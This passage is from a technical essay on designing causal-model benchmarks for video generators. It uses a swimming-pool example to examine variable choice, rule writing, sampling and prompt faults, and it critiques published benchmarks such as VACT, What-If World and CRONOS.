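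The specialists rejected time of day because it changes how a scene looks rather than how anything moves, and because shadows and contrast change with it. That makes sense for a test of physics, but a test of whether a generator produces usable footage of driving at dusk would need to include it. Requiring a variable to apply to both domains can also exclude factors that matter in only one. Tyre pressure affects braking, but robot arms have no tyres, so designers would have to drop it or make it part of a broader variable, such as grip. This requirement is unnecessary for a test that covers a single domain, such as swimming pools.

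They also merged weight and density into mass, because mass is what matters when a gripper touches an object. The same merger would not work in the pool model, because a log has more mass than a pebble but still floats. Merging two variables is safe only if they have the same effect on every outcome in the graph.

### Turning quantities into yes or no

Size, speed and density are all continuous, so each needs a cut-off. Density has a natural one, because a solid object sinks if it is denser than water and floats if it is less dense. Cai and colleagues describe a similar threshold for cars, where harder braking gradually shortens the stopping distance until the car stops before hitting something. Size and speed have no obvious boundary at the pool, so the tester has to pick one.

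Suppose that Large means at least 5 cm across, and Fast means at least 6 metres per second on reaching the water, about the speed of a stone that has fallen 1.8 metres. Someone then drops a golf ball from a height of one metre. The ball is about 4.3 cm across and slightly denser than water, and it reaches the surface at about 4.4 metres per second. The table shows what the rules predict for these cut-offs, and for lower ones:

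| Large means at least | Fast means at least | The ball counts as | Sink | Splash | Ripples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 6 m/s | small and slow | yes | no | no |
| 4 cm | 6 m/s | large and slow | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 cm | 4 m/s | small and fast | yes | yes | yes |

The ball and the water are the same in every row. A generator that draws a splash breaks the rules under the original cut-offs and follows them if the tester lowers either one. The easiest way to keep the result from depending on the cut-offs like this is to test only objects far from them, such as pebbles and boulders, but then the test can't show how the generator handles medium-sized objects such as golf balls.

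Yang and colleagues defend yes-or-no values because people often think of speeds as just fast or slow, and they leave variables with more values to future work. Two values are sometimes too few. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner with a stuck door and an alarm that he forgot to turn off. A solid push opens the door, but any push sets off the alarm. A yes-or-no variable for a solid push explains whether the door opens but not whether the alarm goes off, so the model needs three values: no push, a normal push and a solid push. The pool example has the same problem if the tester counts faint ripples, because lowering a stone gently into the water makes ripples but no splash.

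*The impact of coarsening an exposure on partial identifiability* (2024) represents a coarse variable with an extra structural equation. For size, that equation would be the cut-off rule, Large = (diameter is at least 5 cm). Adding diameter to the graph gives Large a parent, so Large is no longer a root, and the arrow into Splash now starts from diameter.

This raises a standard objection in epidemiology. If Fast covers every speed from 6 metres per second upwards, do(Fast) is many interventions, which may have different effects. Lee, Hubbard and Schuler (2024) reply in *Bridging Binarization* that the comparison still has a definite meaning, because it gives the average result of a policy that bans everything on one side of the cut-off and leaves the remaining values in their original proportions. If a quarter of throws are at 4 metres per second, a quarter at 7 and half at 9, banning slow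 throws leaves a third at 7 and two-thirds at 9.

The reply works if the tester knows the proportions. Suppose that small stones make a splash only above 8 metres per second. If a generator draws fast throws in the proportions above, two-thirds of them will make a splash. If another generator draws half of its fast throws at 7 metres per second and half at 9, half of them will. Both generators model the physics correctly, but they get different scores, and neither gets full marks under a rule that requires a splash for every fast throw.

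Coarse values can also make an arrow seem to be missing. *Coarsening Bias from Variable Discretization in Causal Functionals* (2026) examines the error that arises when an analyst sorts a variable that lies between a cause and an outcome into bins. The error grows with how far the cause shifts the variable's average inside a bin, and with how steeply the outcome changes there. At the pool, Splash lies between Large and Ripples. Say the spray averages 20 cm high for small stones and 50 cm for large ones, and every 10 cm of spray adds 1 millimetre to the ripples. Large stones then make ripples 3 millimetres higher, although Splash is "yes" for both. A tester who measured the ripples might add an arrow from Large to Ripples, when the problem is that "yes" covers both small and big splashes.

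### How a bad choice of variables shows

If a tester treats an outcome as a root, some settings become impossible. Adding Sink to the three roots of the pool model gives sixteen settings, and eight of them contradict the rule Sink = Dense. Half the prompts will then describe something like a solid stone that floats. If the generator's output shows the stone sinking, the physics is right but the output doesn't match the prompt, and it is unclear how to score that.

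Two roots can have values that cannot occur together, even if neither root causes the other. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly. Nobody can make her say it loudly without saying it, so one of the four combinations is meaningless. A pool model with separate roots for "someone throws the object" and "someone throws the object fast" has the same problem. It should instead use a single variable with three values: no throw, a gentle throw and a fast throw.

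The values of a single variable, by contrast, must exclude one another and, as *Discovering Agents* also requires, cover every possibility. A variable called Landing with the values "sinks" and "splashes" fails both requirements, because a boulder does both and a feather does neither. Some variables also make sense only if something else has happened. If the tester adds a root for whether the object reaches the pool, Sink has no sensible value when the object misses, since an object on the grass neither sinks nor floats. It's simpler to fix the scene so that the object always reaches the water.

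An omitted cause is harder to notice, because every setting is possible and most results look fine. Say a tester collects 200 clips of boulders, and in 20 the pool has frozen over. A generator with perfect physics will show a splash in the other 180 and none in the 20, so the rule is right 90% of the time. The failures look like random error until someone sorts them by season and finds they are all in winter. The tester can then add a root for ice, or specify open water in every prompt. An omitted cause does no harm if it stays the same throughout the test, like the oxygen in the forest fire.

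Halpern and Hitchcock suggest checking whether a model has enough variables by adding more and seeing whether the answer changes. Their question is which event caused a particular result, and they suspect that adding a variable matters only if it changes the pattern of paths in the graph. A small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire only adds a step to an existing path. Similarly, a variable for displaced water between Large and Splash would probably make no difference, whereas a variable for ice adds a new arrow into Splash.

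A variable can also be too coarse to have a single effect. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines LDL, which doctors associate with a higher risk of heart disease, and HDL, which they associate with a lower risk. The effect of raising total cholesterol therefore depends on which kind is raised. One of the VACT models has a similar problem. Under its rule, a knife slices butter if the butter is solid and the knife moves downward. But "not solid" includes both softened butter, which a knife cuts easily, and melted butter, which it can't slice. One of the prompts for butter that isn't solid describes a knife "slicing perfectly through softened butter", although the outcome under the rule is no slicing. The prompt passed a manual check that compared it with the requested root values.

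This kind of fault appears when different ways of producing the same value lead to different outcomes. A tester can look for it by describing each setting in several ways, such as softened butter in some prompts and melted butter in others, and comparing the results.

The direction of causation between two variables can depend on how someone changes them. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes a system in which X₁ affects Y₁, and Y₂ affects X₂. Raising the average of the two X's through X₁ also raises the average of the two Y's, but raising it through X₂ does nothing to the Y's. Raising the Y average through Y₂ raises the X average. Someone who can only change X₁ will conclude that the X average causes the Y average, and someone who can only change Y₂ will conclude the reverse.

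*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) goes further and argues that the variables people typically work with have no well-defined do() operation at all. This is a serious problem for someone trying to learn a causal graph from records, but less so for a tester, who can specify exactly how to make the change, for example by replacing a 2 cm granite ball with a 20 cm one. The result then applies to that replacement, and the tester would need to test other objects to find out whether it applies to size in general.

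## Writing the rules and checking them

After choosing the variables, a tester draws the arrows between them and writes a rule for each outcome. To decide where the arrows go, the tester can take the variables two at a time and ask whether changing one would change the other while everything else in the model stayed fixed. If the answer is yes for at least one setting of the other variables, the model needs an arrow. For example, Speed has an arrow into Splash even though it matters only for small, dense objects.

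VACT stores its rules in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A rule in this form is a list of alternatives, any one of which is enough for the outcome, and each alternative is a set of conditions that must all hold. The pool rules for Sink and Ripples already have this form, and the rule for Splash becomes:

Splash = (Dense AND Large) OR (Dense AND Fast)

Every true-or-false rule has a DNF, because a tester can read one off the table of settings. Three rows of the pool table have a splash, and writing each row as an alternative gives a correct but clumsy rule:

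Splash = (Dense AND NOT Large AND Fast) OR (Dense AND Large AND NOT Fast) OR (Dense AND Large AND Fast)

The last two alternatives differ only in speed, so they merge into Dense AND Large. The first and last differ only in size, so they merge into Dense AND Fast. Merging also reveals unnecessary arrows. The rule Sink = (Dense AND Large) OR (Dense AND NOT Large) contains Large but reduces to Sink = Dense, so the graph shouldn't have an arrow from Large to Sink.

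DNF makes rules easy to review because a reader can check each alternative separately, for example by asking whether a large, dense object always makes a splash. But any setting that no alternative covers counts as a "no", so a tester who forgets to consider beach balls has still ruled out a splash from one.

### Where the rules come from

A tester can get rules from a language model, from people without special training, from experts or from a physics simulator. They differ in price, in the scenes they can handle and in the mistakes they tend to make:

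| Source | Cost | Coverage | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | About $0.74 per SCM in VACT | Almost any scene that fits in a sentence | Plausible rules that miss exceptions |
| Lay annotators | 15 yuan (about $2) per SCM in VACT | Everyday scenes | Uneven choice of variables, slips in longer rules |
| Experts | Their hourly rate | Their own field | Fewer factual errors, but disagreement about borderline cases |
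| Physics simulator | High to build a scene, low to rerun it | Effects that its equations include | Missing physics, wrong material properties |

The difference in price between a language model and lay annotators hardly matters, so it makes more sense to choose between them by their errors. At VACT's prices, 60 SCMs cost about $44 from the language model and $125 from people, while the clips for testing one commercial generator, Kling, cost about $260. The tester also reuses the rules for every generator, so one wrong rule affects all the later results.

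### How VACT writes its rules

Yang and colleagues have OpenAI's o1 write each SCM in one continuous conversation with three steps:

1. **Factors.** From a one-line scenario, o1 lists the important causes and outcomes, with a short explanation of each. The user can put a word in brackets, as in "Knife slicing through (butter)", to insist that it become a variable.
2. **Graph.** It draws arrows between the factors in a standard file format for graphs.
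3. **Rules.** It writes a DNF for every outcome, using only that outcome's parents.

A program checks the answers to the last two steps and sends any error message back to o1, which then tries again. The checks are mechanical, and it is worth seeing which faults they would catch in a draft of the pool model:

| Fault in the draft | Result of the program's checks |
|---|---|
| Arrows from Splash to Ripples and from Ripples to Splash | Rejected, because the graph has a cycle |
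| A variable Sunny with no arrows | Rejected, because the node is isolated |
| An arrow from Large to Splash, but the rule Splash = Dense AND Fast | Rejected, because the rule doesn't match the graph |
| No rule for Sink | Rejected, because every outcome needs exactly one rule |
| Sink = NOT Dense | Accepted |

The program can't detect the last fault, which is the only one about physics. To catch it, o1 checks its own answer against a more detailed list of requirements, including that the rules be true of the real world. It can keep the answer, revise it or, while working on the rules, redraw the graph. Yang and colleagues found that o1 usually accepted its answer after three checks. But the self-check relies on the same knowledge that produced the rule, so it is better at catching oversights than at correcting errors in that knowledge.

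### The comparison with human annotators

Yang and colleagues had o1 write three SCMs for each of 20 scenarios. Three undergraduates, two in physics and one in computer science, each wrote one SCM per scenario, following the same instructions. Five other undergraduates then scored all 120 SCMs without knowing who or what had written them, on a scale from 1 (essential errors that call for a rewrite) to 4 (completely correct).

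| Criterion | o1 | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: variables are visible, yes-or-no, with independent roots | 3.91 | 3.80 |
| Rationality: the SCM includes the most important factors | 3.49 | 3.51 |
| Soundness: the rules are correct | 3.78 | 3.63 |
| Average | 3.73 | 3.65 |

o1's clearest advantage is in soundness, but this may be partly because it attempted less. Yang and colleagues note that o1 considered fewer factors and wrote simpler rules, while some of the students overcomplicated theirs. Under one student's rule, a bullet left a hole in the back of an object if the bullet was fast and the object was hard. If every rule had a 5% chance of being wrong, an SCM with two rules would be entirely correct 90% of the time, and one with five rules only 77%.

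Yang and colleagues also barred the students from using textbooks, because they wanted to compare o1 with common sense. Their result is only that o1 writes rules about as well as students relying on intuition. A careful person with a reference book might do much better.

A bigger problem is that none of the raters had relevant expertise. Three studied computer science, one mathematics and one economics. They could spot a rule that contradicts common sense, but not a false rule that sounds right. One of them gave all 60 of o1's SCMs full marks for soundness.

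### What wrong rules do to the scores

The supplement to the VACT paper prints the complete rules for four of those 60 SCMs, which Yang and colleagues had picked at random to check the wording of their prompts. The rule for a burning ball of paper is fine: a pile of paper catches fire if the ball is burning and touches it. The other three SCMs all contain at least one doubtful rule:

- The butter rule, discussed earlier, wrongly treats soft butter as impossible to slice.
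- Water comes out of a sponge exactly when the sponge is wet and a hand fully compresses it, and the sponge visibly changes shape exactly when the hand fully compresses it. Half a squeeze is normally enough for both.
- A block of ice cracks exactly when the hammer that hits it has a metal head. A heavy wooden mallet can crack ice too, and a light tap with a metal hammer may not.

The rater who gave full marks throughout must have judged all of these rules completely correct. The remaining SCMs probably contain similar rules. The expected outcomes in one of the printed prompts, for a boot stepping into mud, include mud getting into an open boot during a light step in thick mud that doesn't splash.

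It is possible to work out what such rules do to a generator that gets the physics right. Yang and colleagues balance their samples, so that half the prompts for an outcome come from settings where the rule predicts it and half from settings where it doesn't. For butter, only one setting predicts slicing, namely solid butter and a downward motion. The other half of the prompts are split evenly among three settings:

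| Butter | Knife moves downward | Share of prompts | Rule predicts slicing | Real knife slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | yes | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| Soft | yes | 1/6 | no | yes |
| Solid | no | 1/6 | no | no |
| Soft | no | 1/6 | no | no |

Suppose that the generator shows every requested condition correctly and that the judge makes no mistakes. The generator then loses marks only in the second row, and its score is

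1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, or about 83%

A generator that drew a knife failing to cut soft butter would score 100%. If half of the prompts in the second row described melted butter, the score of a generator with correct physics would rise to about 92%. But all three printed prompts for that row describe a knife going easily through soft butter, so a generator would lose marks for drawing what the prompt described.

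The rule for ice is worse. If the blows in the clips are hard enough to crack ice with any hammer, a physically correct generator shows cracks every time. Under the rule, that counts as right for the metal hammers and wrong for the rest, so the generator scores 50%. A generator that showed ice cracking at the slightest touch would get the same score.

The same calculation gives 83% for water coming out of the sponge and 50% for its change of shape. VACT averages the outcomes within each SCM, so the sponge SCM gets 67%. The ice SCM gets 75% if its other rule, that the block moves only on an unstable surface, is correct. The burning paper gets 100% and the butter 83%, so perfect physics would average about 81% across the four SCMs.

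The ten generators that Yang and colleagues tested scored between 53% and 59% across all 60 SCMs, so wrong rules can't be the main reason for those results. When the researchers instead calculated the expected outcomes from the causes actually visible in each clip, the scores rose to between 70% and 76%, much closer to 81%. Four SCMs are too few to establish a ceiling for the whole benchmark, but the gap between 76% and 100% may not be entirely due to the generators.

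Yang and colleagues also tested three of the generators on the SCMs that the students wrote. The generators scored 54% to 55% on these and 55% to 59% on o1's SCMs, which Yang and colleagues take as support for the automatic method. The similarity is weak support, because with balanced samples a generator that produces the same outcome whatever the conditions scores 50% under any rule, right or wrong. Their analysis suggests that generators often do this, for example by showing a candle that stays lit in wind and rain.

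### Correcting the rules

Some wrong rules can be fixed just by choosing a better variable. Replacing "solid" with "melted" gives Sliced = Downward AND NOT Melted, which is also true of soft butter. To find such faults, a tester can ask someone to think of a real case that contradicts each row in the table of settings, taking the rows one at a time. The table for the pool example has only eight rows. Yang and colleagues recommend a human check where quality matters a great deal.

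Comparing several SCMs for the same scenario is another easy way to find faults. In a different SCM that o1 wrote for the hammer and the ice, the causes are whether the block is small and whether the hammer hits it directly. At least one of the SCMs must leave out something that matters. A tester who saw the difference would consider the force of the blow, the size of the block and the hammer's material together.

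Experts can supply better rules, but they won't always agree on them. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) describes a way to score answers despite such disagreement. Its benchmark is for AI tools that build simulation models of things like epidemics and organizational change. In the causal-reasoning tests, a tool reads a short background text and draws a causal model. Experts have agreed beforehand on groups of variables and links that any good model must contain. The tool gets credit for a group only if its model includes all of the group's variables and links and correctly shows whether each link is positive or negative. The scoring ignores anything else in the model, since many different models of an epidemic can be reasonable.

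The same idea works for the pool if experts fill in the table of settings independently. They would presumably all expect a splash from a boulder and none from a feather. They might disagree about a beach ball thrown hard, in which case the tester can leave that row out of the score, though the test then no longer covers that case. The BEAMS scoring also doesn't penalize extra links, so copying it exactly would miss a prediction worth checking in generated video, which is that there is no arrow from Large to Sink.

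The BEAMS results are also a reason for caution about letting language models supply the rules. When seven models drew causal diagrams, each passed at most one of the three causal-reasoning tests. They passed between 83% and 100% of 24 other tests, which only required turning plain sentences about made-up nouns into a diagram. Three tests are a small sample, and epidemics are harder to model than swimming pools. Still, Metcalf and Schoenberg conclude that users should describe the variables and likely links in detail and let the model organize them. For a tester, that would mean collecting the rules from an expert and using the language model to put them into DNF.

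An algorithm writes both those sentences about made-up nouns and the correct diagram, so there is exactly one right answer and no risk of a wrong rule. This works for testing whether a system can follow a description, but a video generator can't draw an object that doesn't exist. For video, the tester can instead run a physics simulator for each setting, varying details such as the angle of entry, and record how often a splash appears. Suppose that in 20 runs of each setting, a small, light object thrown slowly never makes a splash and a small, dense object thrown fast makes one 18 times. The first result gives a definite "no" for the table, but the second needs a different kind of rule.

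### Rules for uncertain outcomes

If an outcome isn't certain, the rule needs exogenous noise. Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025), in *CausalProfiler*, use a convenient form for this in a program that generates random SCMs. They divide the possible values of the noise into regions and give each region its own table of results. To write the earlier case of one throw in ten entering too cleanly to splash in this form, let U be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely:

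- If U is below 0.9, Splash = (Dense AND Large) OR (Dense AND Fast).
- Otherwise there is no splash.

A large, dense object now makes a splash 90% of the time. A single clip without a splash no longer contradicts the rule, so the tester has to count splashes across many clips. In 20 clips of boulders, a generator that follows the rule would produce 18 splashes on average, and fewer than 15 only about 1% of the time. A generator that makes every boulder splash is harder to detect. One that follows the rule would still produce 20 splashes in 20 clips 12% of the time, and it takes 44 splashes in a row to bring that probability below 1%.

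The probability should describe variation that the tester has chosen not to control, such as the angle of entry, rather than make up for a variable the tester forgot. One could make the butter rule fit better by stating that a knife has a 70% chance of slicing butter that isn't solid, but the right figure would depend on the ratio of soft to melted butter in the prompts.

### Checking a program that generates models

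Some testers need hundreds of SCMs and write a program to produce them. A bug in that program could make the answer key wrong even if every rule is as intended. Panayiotou and colleagues checked their program at each of Pearl's three levels, using SCMs with a few discrete variables.

At the level of association, they tested the Markov condition, which links the arrows in a graph to the statistics of its data. If the exogenous variables are independent, each variable is independent, given its parents, of everything that isn't one of its effects. In the pool example, once an observer knows whether there was a splash, the speed of the throw gives no further information about the ripples. The program listed the independences that each graph implied, drew 50,000 samples from the SCM and tested whether they held. About 5% of the tests failed.

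The tests at the level of intervention checked the rules of do-calculus. Under each rule, two expressions are equal if the graph meets certain conditions. For instance, if nothing affects both speed and splash, P(Splash | Fast) must equal P(Splash | do(Fast)). The program simulated both sides of each equation and compared them, and about 5.5% of these tests failed.

Panayiotou and colleagues attribute most of the failures to chance variation in finite samples. That is plausible, because even a correct program would fail about 5% of the time if they used the conventional 5% significance level. A failure rate of 30% would have suggested a bug.

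At the counterfactual level, the noise stays fixed, so the answers must match exactly. The checks are three axioms. Effectiveness requires that a variable has the value an intervention sets it to. Composition requires that forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Reversibility concerns feedback and holds automatically in a correctly solved DAG. All three held in every case. They can catch programming errors, such as code that sets Splash to "no" and then recalculates it from density, size and speed.

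An SCM with the rule Sink = NOT Dense would pass all of these checks, because they test whether the program's calculations match its graph and equations. A tester with a single handwritten model of a pool will usually learn more by showing the eight-row table to someone who knows about water.

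## Setting the conditions and sampling them

After writing the rules, the tester has to set each combination of root values in the system under test. A physics simulator comes close to carrying out do(Fast = yes) literally, because the tester enters a speed and the simulated object moves at that speed. A video generator usually has no speed setting, so the tester can only write "thrown fast" in the prompt, and the object in the clip may still drift down slowly.

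It helps to treat the requested value and the value in the clip as two variables with an arrow between them:

Fast in the clip = g(requested speed, rest of the prompt, seed)

Here g is the generator, whose inner workings the tester doesn't know, and the seed is the random number it starts from. The tester intervenes on the requested speed, but the speed in the clip is an outcome. Similarly, doctors running a drug trial decide who receives the pills but can't ensure that patients take them.

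In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the judge found the requested value for only 58% to 64% of root variables, depending on the generator, compared with 50% for random guessing. The tester therefore has to decide how to score clips that don't show the requested value.

The rest of the prompt is in the formula because it can also affect the speed. A generator may draw stones flying fast and feathers floating down, regardless of the speed the tester requests. Density then affects speed again in the clips, even though the tester chose the two independently in the prompts.

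Some companies also have a language model rewrite users' prompts before the generator receives them. The language model could add that the feather settles gently on the surface, and a correct clip would then reflect the language model's knowledge of feathers. Yang and colleagues left this feature off wherever they could.

Images can fix some conditions more firmly than words. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) builds scenes in the video-game engine Unreal Engine, setting an object's starting position and the push it receives. It then gives a video generator the opening frame and a prompt that describes the intended motion. The frame fixes the object's appearance and the camera's position, but a still image can't show how fast something is moving. When the generator received five frames instead of one, the share of videos that passed every quality check rose from 19% to 30%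 for the open model Cosmos3-Super. It also rose for two of the other three models tested both ways.

### All combinations of root values

The pool has three roots and therefore eight settings. For each setting, VACT has the language model GPT-4o write ten short prompts, instructing it to express every root value and leave out the outcomes. Writing the prompts costs about half a cent per SCM. Each extra root doubles the number of settings, from 32 for five roots to 1,024 for ten. Because generating video is expensive, a tester whose SCM has many roots can only test a sample of the settings.

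If every setting is equally likely to be sampled, a generator that never draws a splash scores 5/8, or about 63%, because Splash is true in only three of the eight pool settings. The problem gets worse as an outcome requires more conditions. In the earlier extension where the water sparkles only if there are ripples and sunshine, Sparkle is true in 3 of 16 settings, so a generator that never draws a sparkle scores about 81%.

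The balanced samples that Yang and colleagues use avoid this. For Splash, half of the clips come from the three settings with a splash and half from the five without one. Suppose a generator draws a splash in a share *p* of its clips, whatever the setting. It is right in *p* of the first half and in 1 − *p* of the second, so on average it scores

½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½

This covers "never" (*p* = 0), "always" (*p* = 1) and everything in between.

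Balancing doesn't remove the advantage of better shortcuts. Take a generator that makes every dense object splash and pays no attention to size or speed. It gets all three splash settings right, along with the four settings in which the object is light. Its only mistake is the small, dense object thrown slowly, and its balanced score is

½ + ½ × 4/5 = 90%

The one setting that exposes the shortcut gets a tenth of the clips. VACT makes ten random draws, and that many draws from the five no-splash settings would miss this one with probability (4/5)¹⁰, or about 11%. A tester who cares about size and speed should give every setting a fixed number of clips and examine each setting's results separately.

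Yang and colleagues need clips for three purposes:

- 10 clips, with settings drawn at random, to find out whether the requested values appear.
- 15 clips, three for each of five settings, to find out whether repeating a request gives the same result.
- 20 clips for each outcome, ten where the rule predicts it and ten where it doesn't, to test the rules.

Without sharing, an SCM needs 25 clips plus 20 for each outcome, or 85 for the pool's three outcomes. But several lists can use the same clip. If the three lists call for a large stone thrown fast two, three and four times, the tester makes four such clips instead of nine. Sharing reduces the total to about 30 to 45 clips per SCM. The benchmark's 60 SCMs took 2,079 clips, or about 35 each.

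They chose these numbers by comparing two generators on one SCM and looking for the smallest samples that could distinguish them. Samples this small may be enough to compare averages over 60 SCMs, but they give weak evidence about any single rule. With 20 clips, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way.

### Pairs that differ in one variable

The alternative is to make two clips that differ in one root and compare them. The pool has twelve such pairs, four for each root, because the other two roots can take four combinations of values. Whether the splash should change depends on which pair the tester picks:

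| Root that changes | Pairs where the splash should change | Pairs where it should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3 | 1 |
| Large | 1 | 3 |
| Fast | 1 | 3 |

Only the small stone distinguishes a perfect generator from one that ignores speed. With the boulder, both generators produce a splash at both speeds. The set of pairs also needs balancing, because a generator that returns the same clip for every prompt gets seven of the twelve pairs right.

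Eight clips, one for each setting, contain all twelve pairs that differ in one root, whereas making the pairs separately takes 24 clips. But a pair isolates the effect of its root only if the pool, the camera and the wording stay the same in all eight clips. VACT varies its wording on purpose, so two of its clips can differ in much more than one root.

*What-If World*, the benchmark of driving and robot-arm videos, goes furthest in holding the rest of the scene constant. Each of its 319 pairs starts from a frame of real footage taken just before the action begins. The prompt describes the camera's position, the state of the scene and the action, and only the action differs within a pair. In one pair, a van drives level with the car carrying the camera, and the car then accelerates hard in one prompt and brakes hard in the other. Neither prompt states which vehicle ends up ahead.

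Some pairs need surroundings that the real frame contradicts, such as an icy road. For these, Cai and colleagues edit the frame with an image generator, intending to change only that condition. An edit can easily alter something else too, so these pairs are less tightly controlled.

An AI judge gives each pair a pass or a fail on four points:

- **Adherence:** the actions in the two videos visibly differ in the way the prompts describe.
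- **Physics:** the videos match until the action starts and then separate in a physically plausible way.
- **Environment:** the background and everything else that the action shouldn't affect are the same in both.
- **Outcome:** the videos end in different states, and the difference has the right direction.

The paired score is the average of the four pass rates. The judge also assesses adherence, physics and environment for each video alone. These are the results for nine generators, as of May 2026:

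| Generator | Videos judged alone | Paired score | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69% | 52% | 45% |
| Veo 3.1 | 69% | 51% | 45% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 70% | 42% | 32% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62% | 39% | 21% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (open) | 51% | 33% | 15% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 53% | 32% | 26% |
| Wan2.2 (open) | 46% | 28% | 17% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open) | 52% | 27% | 11% |
| CogVideoX1.5 (open) | 34% | 23% | 11% |

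No generator gets above 52% on the paired score, and the four open models average about 28%. Even 28% overstates how well they do, because a generator that returned exactly the same video for both prompts would score 25%, failing on adherence, physics and outcome but passing on environment. In one group of 30 overtaking scenes, HunyuanVideo 1.5 had this pattern of results, passing every environment check and failing all the others. The outcome column is therefore a better guide to whether a generator responds to the change.

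Cai and colleagues stress the difference between the first two columns. HunyuanVideo 1.5 passes the physics check for 64% of single videos but only 12% of pairs, and Seedance 2.0 ranks first on single videos but third on pairs. They conclude that many failures appear only when someone compares the two videos.

The reported numbers suggest that nearly all the failed pairs contained at least one video with a fault that the judge could see without a comparison. Outcomes were wrong in 2,159 of the 2,871 pairs. In 314 pairs, both videos passed every check on their own, and the outcome was wrong in only 8% of those, or about 26 pairs. The visible fault could be something irrelevant, like a building that melts in the background, so the comparison is still needed to find out whether the generator responded to the change.

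The outcome scores also vary a great deal with the type of change:

| What changes | Outcome correct |
|---|---|
| Force or degree of the action | 40.4% |
| Position of the action | 30.9% |
| Material or weather | 23.9% |
| Obstacles and object mass | 15.5% |
| Order or timing of actions | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | 14.2% |

In a typical friction failure, a car brakes on a dry road in one video and on ice in the other. The generator draws the snow, but the car stops in the same distance. Cai and colleagues suggest that generators do well when a change has dramatic visible effects and badly when it affects a hidden property like friction, although friction is no harder to simulate than force.

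That explanation only partly fits the results. The 40.4% for force is an average over three kinds of scene. Outcomes are right 75% of the time for gentle versus hard acceleration, but only about 32% for gentle versus hard braking and 24% for pushes by a robot arm. Hard braking is not a subtle event. Grok Imagine gets 83% of outcomes right when a following car speeds up and none when it slows down. Familiarity seems at least as likely an explanation if training footage contains more cars pulling away than cars braking behind others, but nobody has checked whether it does.

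Another possible explanation for the low scores is that generators can draw the right outcome but can't work out what it should be. When Cai and colleagues tested this by adding the outcome to the prompts for Grok Imagine, the outcome score rose from 45% to 52%. The comparison is rough because the second figure covers slightly fewer types of scene, but adding the outcome clearly didn't solve the problem.

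Each prompt in *What-If World* produces only one video. A generator's output varies somewhat between runs of the same prompt, so a single pair can pass or fail by luck. Averages over hundreds of pairs are more reliable than one generator's score on 15 scenes. A tester at the pool could generate each pair with several seeds to see how often the difference appears.

### Changes that should make no difference

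The pool graph has no arrow from Large to Sink, so a pebble and a boulder should both sink. Colour isn't in the graph, so painting the stone red shouldn't affect anything else.

*CRONOS* contains many changes of this kind. Its three events are an object that rolls off an edge, an object that hits another, and an object that rolls behind something and reappears. Begiristain and colleagues render each event in many versions, changing four things:

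| Change | Should the object move in the same way? |
|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Yes, although the motion looks different on screen |
| Appearance, such as colour | Yes |
| Scene | Not always, for instance if the edge is higher |
| Kind of object | Not always, because mass and friction can change |

Only the first two are pure tests of absent arrows. For the others, a good generator should change the motion where the physics requires it.

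The design combines the two approaches from earlier. It includes every combination of the four factors, except that the camera doesn't move in scenes where an object disappears from view. For the analysis, Begiristain and colleagues group videos that share a seed and differ in only one factor.

The generator can't determine an object's exact mass from the opening frame, so more than one continuation is acceptable. The test therefore uses three simulated versions of every scene, each with different physical parameters, and compares each generated video with the version it matches best.

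Eight open models, four of them tested with both one frame and five frames, had success rates between 1% and 36%. MiniMax-H3 had the highest rate. A video counts as a success only if it passes every check, including checks that the background is stable and the object keeps its shape, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model gets the physics wrong.

To measure the effect of a change, Begiristain and colleagues calculate

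sensitivity = average difference in quality after the change ÷ average difference in quality after a new seed

If the quality scores of two videos typically differ by 0.09 when the camera moves and by 0.06 when only the seed changes, the sensitivity to viewpoint is 0.09/0.06 = 1.5. A sensitivity below 1 means that the change affects the score less than a new seed does.

Changes in appearance mattered least, but for the two weakest models, MAGI-1 and CogVideoX1.5, changing the object's colour affected quality at least as much as changing the seed. Moving the camera had a large effect on every model, even though it doesn't alter the physical event. Models with higher success rates tended to be less sensitive (rank correlation −0.87). MiniMax-H3 was an exception: it was the least affected by new objects and colours but highly sensitive to changes of viewpoint and scene.

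These figures are weaker evidence about absent arrows than they might appear. Sensitivity compares the videos' quality, not what happens in them. If a red ball rolls off the left side of a table and a blue one rolls off the right, and both videos look equally good, the sensitivity is zero. The denominator is also an average over all the models, so a model whose videos vary a lot from run to run can get a high sensitivity even if it has no particular problem with colour. Dividing by each model's own variation between seeds would separate the effect of colour from that variation.

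For the pool, it is more direct to generate clips of a red ball and a blue ball and compare how often each makes a splash. Showing that there is no difference takes many clips. If the generator draws a splash about half the time, the tester needs around 190 clips of each colour to estimate the difference to within 10 percentage points. Fewer are needed if the result is nearly always the same.

A generator that draws a splash every time passes all of these tests, so they show little unless they are combined with pairs in which the outcome should change. A generator that responds to density but not to colour gets both parts of the graph right.

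### Faults in prompts

A prompt can fail as an intervention by revealing the outcome, leaving out a root variable or accidentally changing a second variable. Yang and colleagues checked 106 of their prompts by hand and found two faults. One prompt was meant to specify a dry sponge but mentioned only a dry hand. The other, about the hammer and the block of ice, was supposed to contain only root values but also said that the ice slides.

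The check seems to have been lenient. The supplement prints all 106 prompts, including 16 for the butter scenario that were supposed to leave out the outcome. All 16 passed the check, but about a dozen include the outcome, with phrases such as "cuts cleanly through" and "fails to cut through". This is probably because the scenario's own wording, "Knife slicing through (butter)", already contains the outcome. A neutral starting sentence, such as "a knife touches a piece of butter", would have made the fault less likely.

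Another prompt is supposed to describe an unlit ball of paper touching a pile of paper. In the prompt, the ball "missed the stack of old newspapers", yet it has a tick beside it. The same sentence appears under the setting without contact, where it belongs, so this may be a copying error in the supplement. If the generators did receive this prompt, any that followed it would have lost a mark for contact but not for the outcome, because an unlit ball doesn't start a fire whether or not it touches the pile.

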